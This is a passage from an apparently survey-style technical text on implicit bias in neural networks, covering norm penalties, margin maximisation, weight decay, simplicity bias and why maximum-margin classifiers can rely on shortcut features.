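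Penalising the biases makes the choice of function depend on where the inputs lie relative to zero. A kink at x = 10 adds about ten times as much to the penalty as the same kink at x = 0, so shifting all the inputs can change which function has the smallest penalty.

Penalising the biases is commonly believed to make little difference in practice. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that the difference is small because gradient updates treat biases and weights alike, so the implicit bias of training applies to both even when the explicit penalty excludes the biases. They support this with toy experiments but do not prove it.

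### Several inputs

With several inputs, each neuron bends the function along a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). Savarese and colleagues considered measuring this bending with the matrix of second derivatives, but found a function whose L2 penalty is positive even though any such measure of it is zero.

In *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, Ongie, Willett and colleagues (2019) derived the smallest L2 penalty with which an infinitely wide ReLU network can represent a given function of d inputs. Their expression uses the Radon transform, which replaces the function with its integrals over all hyperplanes. For smooth functions and odd d, the penalty is, up to a constant factor, the total absolute size of the (d + 1)th derivative of these integrals as the hyperplane moves along its normal direction. With d = 1, this is again the total change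 of slope. The result assumes free biases and one unpenalised linear term.

A smooth round bump of fixed height and radius ε has a penalty proportional to 1/ε, so fitting one stray example with a narrow spike incurs a large penalty. A pyramid surrounded by a flat region generally has an infinite penalty, because its creases stop at the edge while a neuron's crease extends forever. Functions with enough integrable derivatives always have a finite penalty, but the number of derivatives needed grows with the number of input dimensions.

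Depth also changes how functions rank by norm. Ongie and colleagues give a function of two inputs that a network with two hidden layers computes with a small norm, but that no network with one hidden layer, however wide, can approximate arbitrarily well with a bounded norm. So the "smallest-norm fit" is defined only for a given architecture.

### Low rank in deeper networks

In a chain of L layers with one weight each, the output is scaled by the product p of the weights. The L2 penalty for a given p is smallest when all the weights are equal in size, and it is then (L/2)·p^(2/L). For two layers this is p, as before. For four layers it is 2√p, so one chain with p = 1 has a penalty of 2, while two chains with p = ½ have a total penalty of 2.83. Savarese and colleagues prove a similar result for networks made of many deep ReLU chains in parallel. In such networks, splitting a chain increases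 the penalty even when the resulting chains are identical.

Ordinary layers share weights between chains, and the corresponding effect there is to lower the rank of the weight matrices. A rank-one matrix reduces its input to a single number and outputs that number times a fixed vector. The cleanest theorem is for deep linear networks, which have no ReLUs and therefore compute linear functions. In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) train such networks by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps) on the logistic or exponential loss. If the total loss starts below the loss of a single example with margin 0, each weight matrix, divided by its norm, converges to a matrix of rank one. The product of the matrices converges in direction to the linear maximum-margin classifier, so adding layers does not change which classifier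 training selects.

For ReLU networks, the known results are weaker. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (El Harzli, Nam and colleagues, 2026) cites a low-rank result by Timor and colleagues (2023) for networks that fit the data with the smallest possible norm. An argument of this kind uses the ratio of each weight matrix's Frobenius norm to its spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The ratio is 1 for a matrix of rank one and greater than 1 for any matrix of higher rank.

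Suppose the inputs have length at most 1, and some ReLU network with k layers and no biases outputs the labels ±1 exactly, with a Frobenius norm of at most B in each layer. A deeper network with L layers can copy it and use the remaining layers to pass the output along on two neurons, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. Each extra layer has a Frobenius norm of √2. After rescaling to make the layers' norms equal, each is at most √2·(B/√2)^(k/L), so the layers of the smallest-norm network with L layers also have norms of at most this size. The spectral norms of its layers must multiply to at least 1, because it maps inputs of length at most 1 to outputs of size 1. The geometric mean of the layers' ratios of Frobenius norm to spectral norm is therefore at most √2·(B/√2)^(k/L).

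With B = 4 and k = 3, this bound is 1.93 for 10 layers and 1.46 for 100. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of independent Gaussian entries has a ratio of about 16, so the bound is quite restrictive. But it applies only to the global minimum of the norm, allows individual layers to have a higher rank, and is weak unless the network is much deeper than it needs to be to fit the data.

El Harzli and colleagues study how low rank affects stability. A network is stable if replacing one training example barely changes its output on new inputs. They prove that a smallest-norm network is stable if an early part of it is stable and the next layer is close to rank one. That layer reduces the early part's output to roughly one number, which can't be close to zero because the later layers would then need large weights to produce an output of size 1. They also construct an unstable smallest-norm network in which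 the early part is stable but the next layer isn't low-rank.

The positive result assumes a layer that gets closer to rank one as the training set grows, which the √2 bound above doesn't guarantee. Its constants are also very large. If the later matrices are exactly rank one, the bound multiplies the instability of the early part by a factor of order B^(2L−k+1), where k is now the position of the low-rank layer. This factor is about 500,000 for B = 2, L = 10 and k = 2.

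### Where gradient flow goes without a penalty

A vanishing L2 penalty selects the maximum-margin direction in a homogeneous network just as it does in a linear model. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, credit this result to Wei and colleagues. It again concerns the global minimum of the penalised loss. What training finds without a penalty is the subject of a theorem that Lyu and Li proved in part and Ji and Telgarsky completed. It has four assumptions:

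- The network is homogeneous, so multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^L. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks qualify, with L equal to the number of layers, if they have no biases or skip connections.
- The output depends on the weights in a reasonably regular way. Formally, it is locally Lipschitz and definable in an o-minimal structure, a condition that excludes endless oscillation and that all the usual layers meet.
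- Training is gradient flow on the summed logistic or exponential loss, with two classes.
- At some point the total loss falls below the loss of a single example with margin 0 (0.69 for logistic, 1 for exponential). Every training example is then classified correctly.

Under these assumptions, the loss tends to zero, the norm of the weights θ tends to infinity, and the direction θ/‖θ‖ converges. The limit is the direction of a KKT point of this problem:

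minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to every training margin being at least 1.

At a KKT point, θ is a non-negative combination of the gradients of the training margins, and only examples with a margin of exactly 1 can have a positive coefficient. This is the network version of the support-vector condition for linear classifiers.

Lyu and Li's proof uses a smoothed version of the normalised margin, which for the exponential loss is log(1/loss)/‖θ‖^L. This smoothed margin never decreases once the loss is below the threshold, and it increases whenever the direction of the weights changes. Since it has an upper bound, the direction must turn very slowly at many moments during training, and at those moments the weights nearly satisfy the KKT conditions. The direction could still circle forever, and Lyu and Li give a smooth homogeneous function on which it does. Ji and Telgarsky ruled this out under the regularity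 condition by proving that the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length.

Lyu and Li prove the KKT result for gradient descent with finite steps only when the network is twice differentiable in its weights, which excludes ReLU networks. Gronich and Vardi credit Tsilivis and colleagues (2025) with extending the result to steepest descent in other norms.

The theorem doesn't guarantee the largest margin. In a linear model every KKT point is the optimum, but in a network a KKT point can be much worse. For example, suppose the network v₁·max(0, w₁x₁) + v₂·max(0, w₂x₂), in which each neuron sees one coordinate, is trained on the single example (1, 3) with label +1. The smallest L2 penalty (half the sum of squared weights) that gives a margin of 1 is 1/3, which the network reaches by using only the second neuron, with v₂ = w₂ ≈ 0.58. Using only the first neuron, with v₁ = w₁ = 1, also satisfies the KKT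 conditions, but its penalty is three times as large.

Training can end at the worse KKT point. If w₂ starts negative, the second neuron outputs zero on the training example, gets no gradient and never changes, while the first neuron grows without limit. If all four weights start positive, the second neuron grows faster and dominates. In this setup the worse KKT point uses only the stable feature, so missing the maximum margin happens to help after a shift.

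The theorem does not prove that gradient flow reaches the minimum norm, although El Harzli and colleagues cite it as proof of this to partly justify studying smallest-norm networks. Guarantees of reaching the global minimum norm exist in special cases, such as deep linear networks. Ji and Telgarsky also prove one for two-layer networks with squared ReLUs, but it requires the neurons' input weights to point in nearly every direction late in training. This takes an enormous number of neurons when the input has many dimensions.

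The theorem also doesn't establish how close a run of realistic length gets to the limit. Lyu and Li do prove that training passes through an approximate KKT point after a certain finite time, but that point needn't be near the final direction. The smoothed margin can differ from the true normalised margin by up to log n/‖θ‖^L for n examples, and ‖θ‖^L grows only like log t, so the difference may shrink as slowly as in the linear case.

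In Lyu and Li's experiments on handwritten digits, the normalised margin of a convolutional network was still rising after 10,000 epochs. It had reached about 0.00018 with a constant learning rate and 0.0012 with a rate that increased as the loss fell. On CIFAR-10, Ji and Telgarsky saw the normalised margins level off both in a network that meets the assumptions and in a DenseNet, which has biases and skip connections and does not meet them.

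### Normalisation layers and weight decay

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals to a standard size. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales each neuron's output to have a fixed spread over the current batch of examples. If a layer's weights w are doubled or halved, the next normalisation step cancels the change, so the network still computes the same function. An L2 penalty on those weights then can't favour one function over another, because the weights for any function can be scaled down until the penalty is arbitrarily close to zero.

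Weight decay still matters because it affects how fast w changes direction. Doubling w halves its gradient, and a vector twice as long needs a step twice as large to turn by the same angle. The effective learning rate for the direction of w is therefore η/‖w‖², where η is the nominal learning rate. The gradient is always perpendicular to w, so without weight decay, each step makes w slightly longer and lowers the effective learning rate.

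Weight decay balances this growth. Suppose each step also shrinks w by a fraction ηλ, and the gradient's size, measured with w rescaled to length 1, stays constant. The norm then settles where growth and shrinkage cancel, after which the direction turns by about √(2ηλ) radians per step, so λ acts as a second learning-rate setting in such a layer. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the direction turns by about 0.01 radians per step, or about half a degree.

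Experiments support this account. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that without weight decay, the growing norm cut the effective learning rate by a factor of ten over the first 50 epochs. It concludes that in networks with batch normalisation, weight decay improves generalisation mainly through the effective learning rate. In *Norm matters* (2018), networks trained without weight decay reached similar accuracy when the learning rate was adjusted at each step to match the effective step sizes of a run with weight decay. *Understanding the Disharmony between Weight Normalization Family and Weight Decay* (2019) argues that with weight normalisation, a related technique, rescaling the learning rate at each step can completely reproduce weight decay.

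The account doesn't cover every layer. *FixNorm* (2021) points out that the final layer of a classifier usually has no normalisation after it, and that earlier experiments showed a clear difference between using and not using weight decay on that layer. An L2 penalty on the final layer can still penalise the function, much as it does for a linear classifier on learned features.

In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) interpret weight decay in another way, as a stabiliser of training. They study language models that normalise the input to each block but add the block's output to an unnormalised running total. The variance of that total grows with depth, and later layers contribute little. In their 32-layer model, replacing any one of 14 layers with a linear map barely raised the loss, so they counted those layers as ineffective. They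 report that weight decay reduces the growth in variance and makes the layers more effective.

The optimiser can also break the link between weight decay and the L2 penalty. The two are equivalent with plain gradient descent, but not with Adam, because Adam divides each weight's gradient, including the penalty's part, by that gradient's typical size. If two equal weights have typical gradients of 1 and 0.01, and the penalty adds only a little to each, the penalty shrinks the second weight about 100 times faster. AdamW, the usual choice for large language models, shrinks the weights separately, after the division, so both shrink by the same fraction.

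As a result, AdamW doesn't minimise the loss plus an L2 penalty. If the gradients settle to constant values, Adam's update for each weight is the sign of its gradient, and AdamW stops when that sign cancels the shrinkage. Each weight then has either a zero gradient or an absolute value of 1/λ, which is the cap on the largest weight in Xie and Li's result. This condition doesn't favour smaller weights below the cap. On the two-point training set, AdamW with the logistic loss can therefore only settle at (1/λ, 1/λ), whereas an L2 penalty gives weights in the ratio 1 to 3.

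## In what sense are the selected solutions simple?

The L2 penalty favours networks with few neurons, little bending and low-rank layers, and papers call all of these "simple". The word has at least six meanings in this literature, and "simplicity bias" changes its meaning with each of them:

| Meaning of "simple" | What one measures |
| --- | --- |
| Small norm | the smallest sum of squared weights with which the model can compute the function |
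| Few pieces | the number of neurons, or of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes |
| Low rank | the number of independent directions that a weight matrix passes on |
| Few input directions | the number of directions in which changing the input changes the output |
| Low frequency | how slowly the output goes up and down as the input moves |
| Short description | the number of bits needed to write the function down in some code |

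They can disagree even on a tiny dataset. Suppose positive examples have x₁ = γ and x₂ = ±1, while negative examples have x₁ = −γ and x₂ = 0. One threshold on x₁ separates the classes, but separating them by x₂ takes two, because the positive examples lie on both sides of the negative ones.

The next table compares two one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, one for each coordinate. Each gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible L2 penalty on its weights and biases.

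| Coordinate used | Lines in the boundary | Neurons | Penalty if γ = 1 | Penalty if γ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ only | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 10.05 |
| x₂ only | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

When γ is 0.1, the network with fewer neurons and a straighter boundary has twice the penalty of the other network. Frequency and description length can also conflict as measures of simplicity. For example, sin(1000x) has a short description but oscillates rapidly.

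### The smallest norm depends on units and parameterisation

In the two-point training set from the first section, the stable feature has size 1 and the shortcut has size 3, so the smallest-norm classifier gets 90% of its margin from the shortcut. If the shortcut is an area in square feet, converting it to square yards changes the 3 to 1/3 and reduces the shortcut's share of the margin to 10%. The new smallest-norm classifier still classifies correctly when the shortcut flips, even though only the units have changed.

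The parameterisation matters just as much. If we write each weight as a product of two numbers and penalise the squares of those numbers, this amounts to penalising |w₁| + |w₂|. With areas in square feet, the smallest solution is then (0, 1/3), which uses only the shortcut. In square yards it is (1, 0), which uses only the stable feature. All four procedures choose from the same set of linear functions.

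Sterkenburg and colleagues use this kind of dependence to question whether preferring low norm amounts to preferring simplicity. Classical learning theory has a theorem that supports preferring simplicity, but it applies to classes of functions rather than individual functions. If a class has limited capacity, meaning a limited ability to fit arbitrary labels, training error is probably close to the error on new data. This holds even for a small class of complicated functions. The family sin(αx) has unlimited capacity, although it has only one parameter.

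Recent explanations of why large networks generalise rely instead on the simplicity of the one function that training returns, where simplicity means a property such as low norm. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking such a property to accuracy on new data. They argue that, without one, calling the property simplicity makes a substantive assumption look like an application of Occam's razor.

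Theorems about norms and margins use the norm to pick out a class of functions, and they usually give useless bounds for networks that fit their data perfectly. Other bounds apply to a single compressed network and are informative, but only if the functions that fit the data can be compressed under a code chosen in advance, which is again an assumption about the data.

They discuss three defences of the assumption without endorsing any. The world might be simple, people might collect and organise data in ways that create simple patterns, or the assumption might hold only in particular domains. For the third, they cite Teney and colleagues, who found the bias of ReLU networks nearly optimal for classifying images but inadequate for tabular data.

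The units example supports their argument. Preferring a low norm assumes that coordinates with large values matter more than those with small values, which may be reasonable for pixels but may be a poor assumption for a table of measurements in different units. The classical theorem also assumes that new data come from the training distribution, so even a matching theorem for low-norm functions would not establish whether they are robust to distribution shift.

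### What networks use when an easy and a hard feature both work

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that best uses it. In the linear feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so the boundary needs one piece. In a k-slab feature, the classes occupy k alternating intervals, so the boundary needs k − 1 pieces. A typical dataset had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which determined the label by itself.

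To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples and checked how well the network's scores still ranked positive examples above negative ones. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the ranking to chance, while shuffling all the slab features left it perfect and hardly changed the scores. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. It also held when the data had 249 complex features and only one linear feature. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained on the same number of examples without the linear feature.

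They repeated the test with images. Each image in their MNIST-CIFAR dataset places a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing 0 with a car and 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues describe the drawback as a loss of margin, meaning distance to the decision boundary. A classifier that averaged over all d features would have a margin of order √d, because an attacker would have to change many features at once. The trained networks' margin didn't grow with d. When they computed a single perturbation to fool one network on many MNIST-CIFAR images, 99.3% of it fell on the digit.

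The preference also persisted when the simple feature was less accurate. With a linear feature that was right 95% of the time and slab features that were always right, fully connected networks reached only 94–95% test accuracy. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay didn't help.

They prove that this happens with the hinge loss on a simplified dataset, which has one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and many noise coordinates. The network has one hidden layer with fixed output weights and starts from small random weights. After a constant number of gradient steps, its weights on the linear coordinate are large, while those on the slab coordinate are still about as small as at the start.

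The slab feature gets almost no gradient early in training because its average correlation with the label is zero. By the time training could start to use it, the linear coordinate already gives nearly every example a margin just under 1, so almost no hinge loss remains. The theorem describes an early stopping point of the kind discussed for linear models. It does not cover what would happen later in training with a loss that never reaches zero.

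However, networks do sometimes use complex features. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, paired each digit with two kinds of photograph and took the label from the photograph. A 1, for example, came with either a car or a cat. The digit therefore narrowed the label to two candidates, and the network learned to use the digit first and then the photograph. On test images with a 1 and any of the four kinds of photograph, it answered "car" or "cat" 99.7% of the time, and it labeled 99% of the dogs as cats. In Shah and colleagues' data, by contrast, the simple feature alone predicted all or nearly all of the labels.

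The network still lost some information about the photographs. When Du retrained only the last layer on data without the pairing, accuracy rose from 49% to 68%, still below the 88% reached by a network trained on photographs alone.

### A theorem about dependence on few directions

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines simplicity by the number of input directions that affect the output. Its definition of simplicity bias also requires that a separate model trained on the remaining directions be accurate, which excludes networks that merely ignore noise.

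Their main theorem concerns infinitely wide one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, trained by gradient flow on the logistic loss. It makes these assumptions:

- The coordinates are independent of one another once the label is known.
- One coordinate separates the classes with a single threshold, with all its values at least γ from zero and γ ≥ 1.
- No other coordinate separates the classes linearly. Each one's values include 0 for negative examples and both −1 and +1 for positive examples, and at least one of them determines the label.
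- Training starts in the "rich" regime, where the weights move far from their initial values, and it converges.

The trained network then uses only the linear coordinate, no matter how many other coordinates there are. The proof relies on a result by Chizat and Bach that such a network, if it converges, reaches the largest possible normalised margin. This result is stronger than the KKT guarantee for finite-width networks.

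The tiny dataset at the start of this section shows why the other coordinates don't help. If a neuron that contributes to the positive class puts some weight on x₂, its output rises on positive examples with x₂ = +1 and falls on those with x₂ = −1. Putting the same amount of norm on x₁ would raise the output on every positive example. Some lower limit on γ is necessary, though. With γ = 0.1, a network that uses only x₂ has half the penalty of one that uses only x₁, so the network with the largest normalised margin must put some weight on x₂.

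So a network with the largest normalised margin can still have a boundary close to the examples. With γ = 1 and 49 coordinates like x₂, the boundary x₁ = 0 is at distance 1 from every example, while a boundary halfway between the nearest examples of opposite classes would be √53/2 ≈ 3.64 away. In this case, maximising the network's output relative to the size of its weights doesn't maximise the size of the smallest successful attack.

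Morwani and colleagues tested the idea by training a one-hidden-layer network on features from a frozen image network. On Waterbirds, they combined 3 of the 2,048 feature directions from one image with the rest from another. The network predicted the first image's label with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 91.9% on unmixed images. A separate model trained on the remaining directions also did well, which is the evidence for a bias. The small number of directions isn't surprising in itself, since a linear two-class classifier would depend on just one.

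They also tried a "lazy" initialisation, from which the weights hardly move. The first layer's rank stayed high throughout training, yet 6 input directions were enough to determine nearly all the predictions on Waterbirds. A network can therefore depend on only a few input directions without having low-rank weights.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) avoids assumptions about the structure of the data. While the weights are small, it approximates training with a simpler function that doesn't depend on the number of neurons. This approximation is enough to prove that a simplicity bias exists, but not to identify the features the network learns.

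### Gradient descent and Adam

The preference for a simple boundary also depends on the optimiser. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained one-hidden-layer ReLU networks on three Gaussian clusters, two positive and one negative. In one setting, the positive clusters are centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and the negative cluster at (−0.375, 0). The best boundary bends around the negative cluster.

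Gradient descent finds a simpler boundary than sign descent, but one that passes closer to the nearest centre. Its boundary is the straight line x₁ = 0, which is 0.225 from the positive centres. Sign descent, which stands in for Adam in the theory, leads to the bent boundary 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0, which is 0.308 from the nearest centre. The largest possible distance is 0.335.

The difference arises because the two positive clusters pull a neuron's second weight in opposite directions. These pulls nearly cancel, so gradient descent turns the neuron towards the first coordinate. But with sign descent, even a small pull left over moves the second weight as far as the first.

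The theorems cover only the case of unlimited data, two input dimensions with equal noise, fixed output weights and bounds on how well separated the clusters are. They also replace the logistic loss with a linear one, which decreases without limit as margins grow, so there are no zero-loss solutions to choose among. In experiments with 5,000 examples, the logistic loss and the full Adam algorithm, the boundaries looked much the same, but Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher.

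The gap was much larger on data with shortcuts, where SGD is gradient descent on small batches of examples:

| Test | SGD | Adam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits with a coloured patch, accuracy after the colours are swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| MNIST-CIFAR with a digit that is right 95% of the time, worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| The same networks after retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 71.0% | 84.7% |
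| Synthetic yes/no features, test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

Adam also had better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, on a dataset of celebrity faces and on two language datasets. But on MNIST-CIFAR, the network trained with Adam still followed the digit in most conflicts: its 14.2% accuracy was far below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Vasudeva and colleagues caution that richer features aren't always preferable, since a simplicity bias can help when the data don't shift.

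### Simplicity as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the preferred feature depends on the amount of training data. They compare a learner to someone who must send the training labels, in as few bits as possible, to a receiver who already has the inputs. The message has two parts. The first describes a model, and the second supplies the information about the labels that the model's predictions leave out. For N examples, the expected length is

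description of the model + N × average bits per label.

Encoding a label takes −log₂ p bits if the model gave it probability p. A perfect model needs no bits per label, and a model that gives each of two labels probability 1/2 needs 1. The full message contains both the model's description and the encoded labels. An inaccurate model with a short description therefore gives the shortest message when there are few examples, but with many examples, a more accurate model saves enough bits on the labels to offset its longer description.

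Two examples use reliabilities from their experiments, in which a network classifies coloured digits as below 5 or at least 5. The description lengths are invented: 20 bits for a model that uses the colour and 2,000 bits for one that uses the digit's shape.

In the first case, the shape always gives the right label and the colour is right 75% of the time. Encoding each label takes 0.81 bits with the colour model and none with the shape model. In the second case, the shape is right 85% of the time, so encoding each label with the shape model takes 0.61 bits. The images come equally often from two environments with opposite colour codes, so colour alone doesn't predict the label. But each image also carries one of 50 watermarks specific to its environment. A model that has memorised all 100 watermarks can identify the environment and get the right label from the colour every time. We assume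 that describing this model takes 8,000 bits.

| Situation | Shortest message as the number of examples grows |
| --- | --- |
| Shape always right, colour right 75% of the time | labels listed one by one up to about 110; colour up to about 2,440; shape from then on |
| Shape right 85% of the time, watermark and colour always right | labels listed one by one up to about 5,130; shape up to about 9,840; watermark and colour from then on |

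In the first situation, more data helps under shift because it provides enough examples for the stable feature to justify its description length. A more predictive shortcut delays the switch to the stable feature. If the colour were right 90% of the time, the switch would come at about 4,220 examples. In the second situation, more data hurts past 9,840 examples, when the learner switches to a cue that fails in any environment with new watermarks. This second switch can happen only because the stable feature is imperfect.

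Marty and colleagues trained small networks on datasets of many sizes and recorded the sizes at which the networks switched from relying on one feature to relying on another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across different noise levels and numbers of watermarks.

The measure of description length behind this result depends on the network. The researchers estimated it by training the same kind of network on data where only one feature was informative and adding up its excess errors before it converged. A feature therefore has a "short description" if the network learns it from few examples. The experiments show that how quickly a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it relies on when several are informative. They don't establish that networks favor features with short descriptions under a measure that is independent of the network.

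The theory also covers more than the choice among zero-loss solutions. A model that follows the colour in the first situation gets a quarter of the training labels wrong, and training ended once the networks stopped improving.

Marty and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that each candidate model uses a separate set of features. If shape predicted the label correctly 85% of the time and colour 75%, with independent errors, a model that used both would need 0.51 bits per label and would beat the shape-only model after about 200 examples. When the two conflicted, it would still follow shape, but with only 65% confidence.

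The description length depends on the learner, so prior training can change it. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network pretrained on varied data has already learned part of what it needs to represent the complex features, so it could switch to a stable complex feature with fewer labelled examples. They haven't tested this, because their networks all started from random weights.

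## Why can a maximum-margin classifier rely on a shortcut when a reliable feature is available?

In the two-point training set, the smallest-norm solution could use the shortcut because no training example contradicted it. Real training sets usually contain exceptions, such as cows on sand, which a classifier that uses only the shortcut gets wrong. In some datasets, these exceptions stop the maximum-margin classifier from relying on the shortcut. In others, the classifier keeps the shortcut and fits each exception separately, using some irrelevant detail of that example.

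### Adding exceptions to the example

Suppose each point in the example gets a third coordinate, which is 0 for the original points. They become (1, 3, 0) with label +1 and (−1, −3, 0) with label −1. The training set also gains a minority example, (1, −3, m) with label +1, and its mirror image, (−1, 3, −m) with label −1. The third coordinate stands for an incidental detail, such as a scratch on the photograph, and m is its size. A solution with zero hinge loss must now satisfy two conditions:

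w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ + m·w₃ ≥ 1.

With m = 0, adding the two conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is (1, 0, 0), which gives the shortcut zero weight. This holds even if only one example in a million is a minority example, because extra copies of an example don't change the maximum-margin classifier.

With m = 10, the smallest solution is about (0.131, 0.290, 0.174). On the minority training example, the stable feature contributes 0.13 to the margin, the shortcut −0.87 and the third coordinate 1.74, for a total of 1. The classifier has memorised the exception by using a detail that doesn't help with new examples. A fresh minority example without the scratch, (1, −3, 0), has a margin of about −0.74, so the classifier mislabels it.

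| Size of the detail, m | Smallest zero-loss weights | Norm | Margin on a fresh minority example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.07, 0.39) | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 3 | (0.36, 0.21, 0.43) | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| 10 | (0.13, 0.29, 0.17) | 0.36 | −0.74 |

The weights (1, 0, 0) have zero loss in every row, but for m = 10 their norm is almost three times that of the selected solution. The selected solution misclassifies fresh minority examples once m² exceeds 4.5. A positive weight on the shortcut doesn't always cause errors, since the classifier in the second row has one and still classifies correctly.

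The number of exceptions also matters, since memorising adds less to the norm of the weights when the exceptions are few and their details are large. With k exceptions, each with a detail of size m in its own coordinate, the first two weights are the same as for a single exception with a detail of size m/√k. When m = 10, the classifier fails on new minority examples if training includes 22 or fewer exceptions and succeeds if it includes 23 or more.

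### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues studied when this happens on tasks that ought to be easy. They required five conditions:

- The stable features determine the label perfectly.
- The stable features have the same distribution in training and testing.
- Once the label is known, the shortcut is independent of the stable features.
- In training, the shortcut takes only two values, +B and −B.
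- The stable features and the shortcut occupy separate coordinates.

Each condition rules out a simpler explanation for failure. Without the fourth, for example, a task could have hundreds of weak shortcuts whose sum separates the training data, and the maximum-margin classifier would give that sum some weight. The four-point dataset with m = 0 meets all five conditions, and the maximum-margin classifier ignores its shortcut. But the classifier failed on another task that meets them, which was to separate handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 using a large set of random features of each image plus one shortcut coordinate. With the shortcut reversed in testing, accuracy was lower the more strongly the shortcut had correlated with the label in training.

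The difference comes from the norm needed to fit the digits. Let A be the smallest norm with which the stable features alone give every training example a margin of at least 1, and let a be the smallest norm that does this for the minority examples only. On the digits and on CIFAR-10, the required norm grows with the number of examples, so a is smaller than A. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew. They observe the growth empirically and suspect that it happens because larger samples include rarer and harder examples.

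A classifier can then fit the data using only the stable features, with norm A. Or it can give the shortcut a weight of 1/B, which adds 1 to every majority margin and subtracts 1 from every minority margin, and use the stable features to add 2 to the minority margins. The squared norm of this second classifier is about 4a² + 1/B², which is far below A² if a is much smaller than A and B isn't tiny.

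The same comparison limits how much the maximum-margin classifier can rely on the shortcut. Let s be the shortcut's contribution to the margin of a majority example, and let κ = a/A.

- The stable features must still supply 1 − s to every majority example, which takes a norm of about (1 − s)A. This can't exceed the norm of the second classifier. If B is large, it follows that s is at least about 1 − 2κ.
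- The shortcut takes s away from every minority example, so the stable features must supply 1 + s there, which takes a norm of at least (1 + s)a. This can't exceed A, so s is at most 1/κ − 1.

The lower bound holds for small κ and assumes that the lowest-norm way to fit the minority doesn't misclassify any majority example. Requiring this hardly changed the norm in the image data. The paper's informal theorem gives a weaker lower bound, 1 − 2√κ, but its proof supports the stronger one above.

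For κ = 0.1, the shortcut contributes at least 0.8 to the margin, so reversing it on a majority example with a margin of 1 would reduce that margin to −0.6 or lower. For κ = 0.9, it contributes at most 0.11. In the extended example with m = 10, A is 1 and a is about 0.10. Including the term for B = 3, the lower bound on s is 0.61, and the actual value is 0.87. The skew in this example is extreme because only the minority points have a scratch. In the digit task, the skew arises simply because the minority has fewer examples.

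Nagarajan and colleagues use the same argument to interpret failures of neural networks, although their theorem covers only linear classifiers. In one experiment, they added a line to CIFAR-10 images and made its colour correlate with the class. A ResNet, a standard image network, lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy after the correlation changed. In another, they tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a few green, with no correlation between tint and animal. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points when every test image had the green tint. They attribute the drop to a less visible correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

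### Statistical skew

A classifier can also rely on the shortcut because training stops before it reaches the maximum-margin direction. The four-point dataset with m = 0 isolates this effect, because its maximum-margin classifier gives the shortcut no weight. Suppose that the stable feature and the shortcut both have size 1, and that they agree in a fraction p of the training examples. With the exponential loss, weights that start at zero and very small steps, the weights after time t satisfy

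w₁ + w₂ = ln(1 + 2pt) and w₁ − w₂ = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

Solving for the two weights gives the following ratios of the shortcut's weight to the stable feature's weight:

| Share of majority examples | t = 10 | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

At the start, every example has the same loss, so the majority examples outweigh the minority and the shortcut's weight increases. As it increases, the loss on the majority examples falls below the loss on the minority examples. The two groups' contributions to the gradient cancel when the shortcut's weight reaches ½·ln(p/(1 − p)), so it can't pass this value. The stable feature's weight continues to grow like ln t, so the ratio of the shortcut's weight to the stable feature's weight falls only like 1/ln t.

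Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar result for any easy-to-learn task in which the stable features have the same distribution in the majority and minority groups. The ratio of the shortcut's contribution to that of the stable features is of order 1/ln t, times a factor that grows with the correlation and is zero when p is ½. They call this cause of failure a statistical skew because it depends on the number of examples in each group, not on where those examples lie.

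In the four-point dataset, the skew causes no errors as long as the shortcut stays the same size, because w₁ − w₂ is always positive after training starts. With a 90% majority and t = 1,000, the shortcut would have to be about six times larger in testing than in training to change a prediction.

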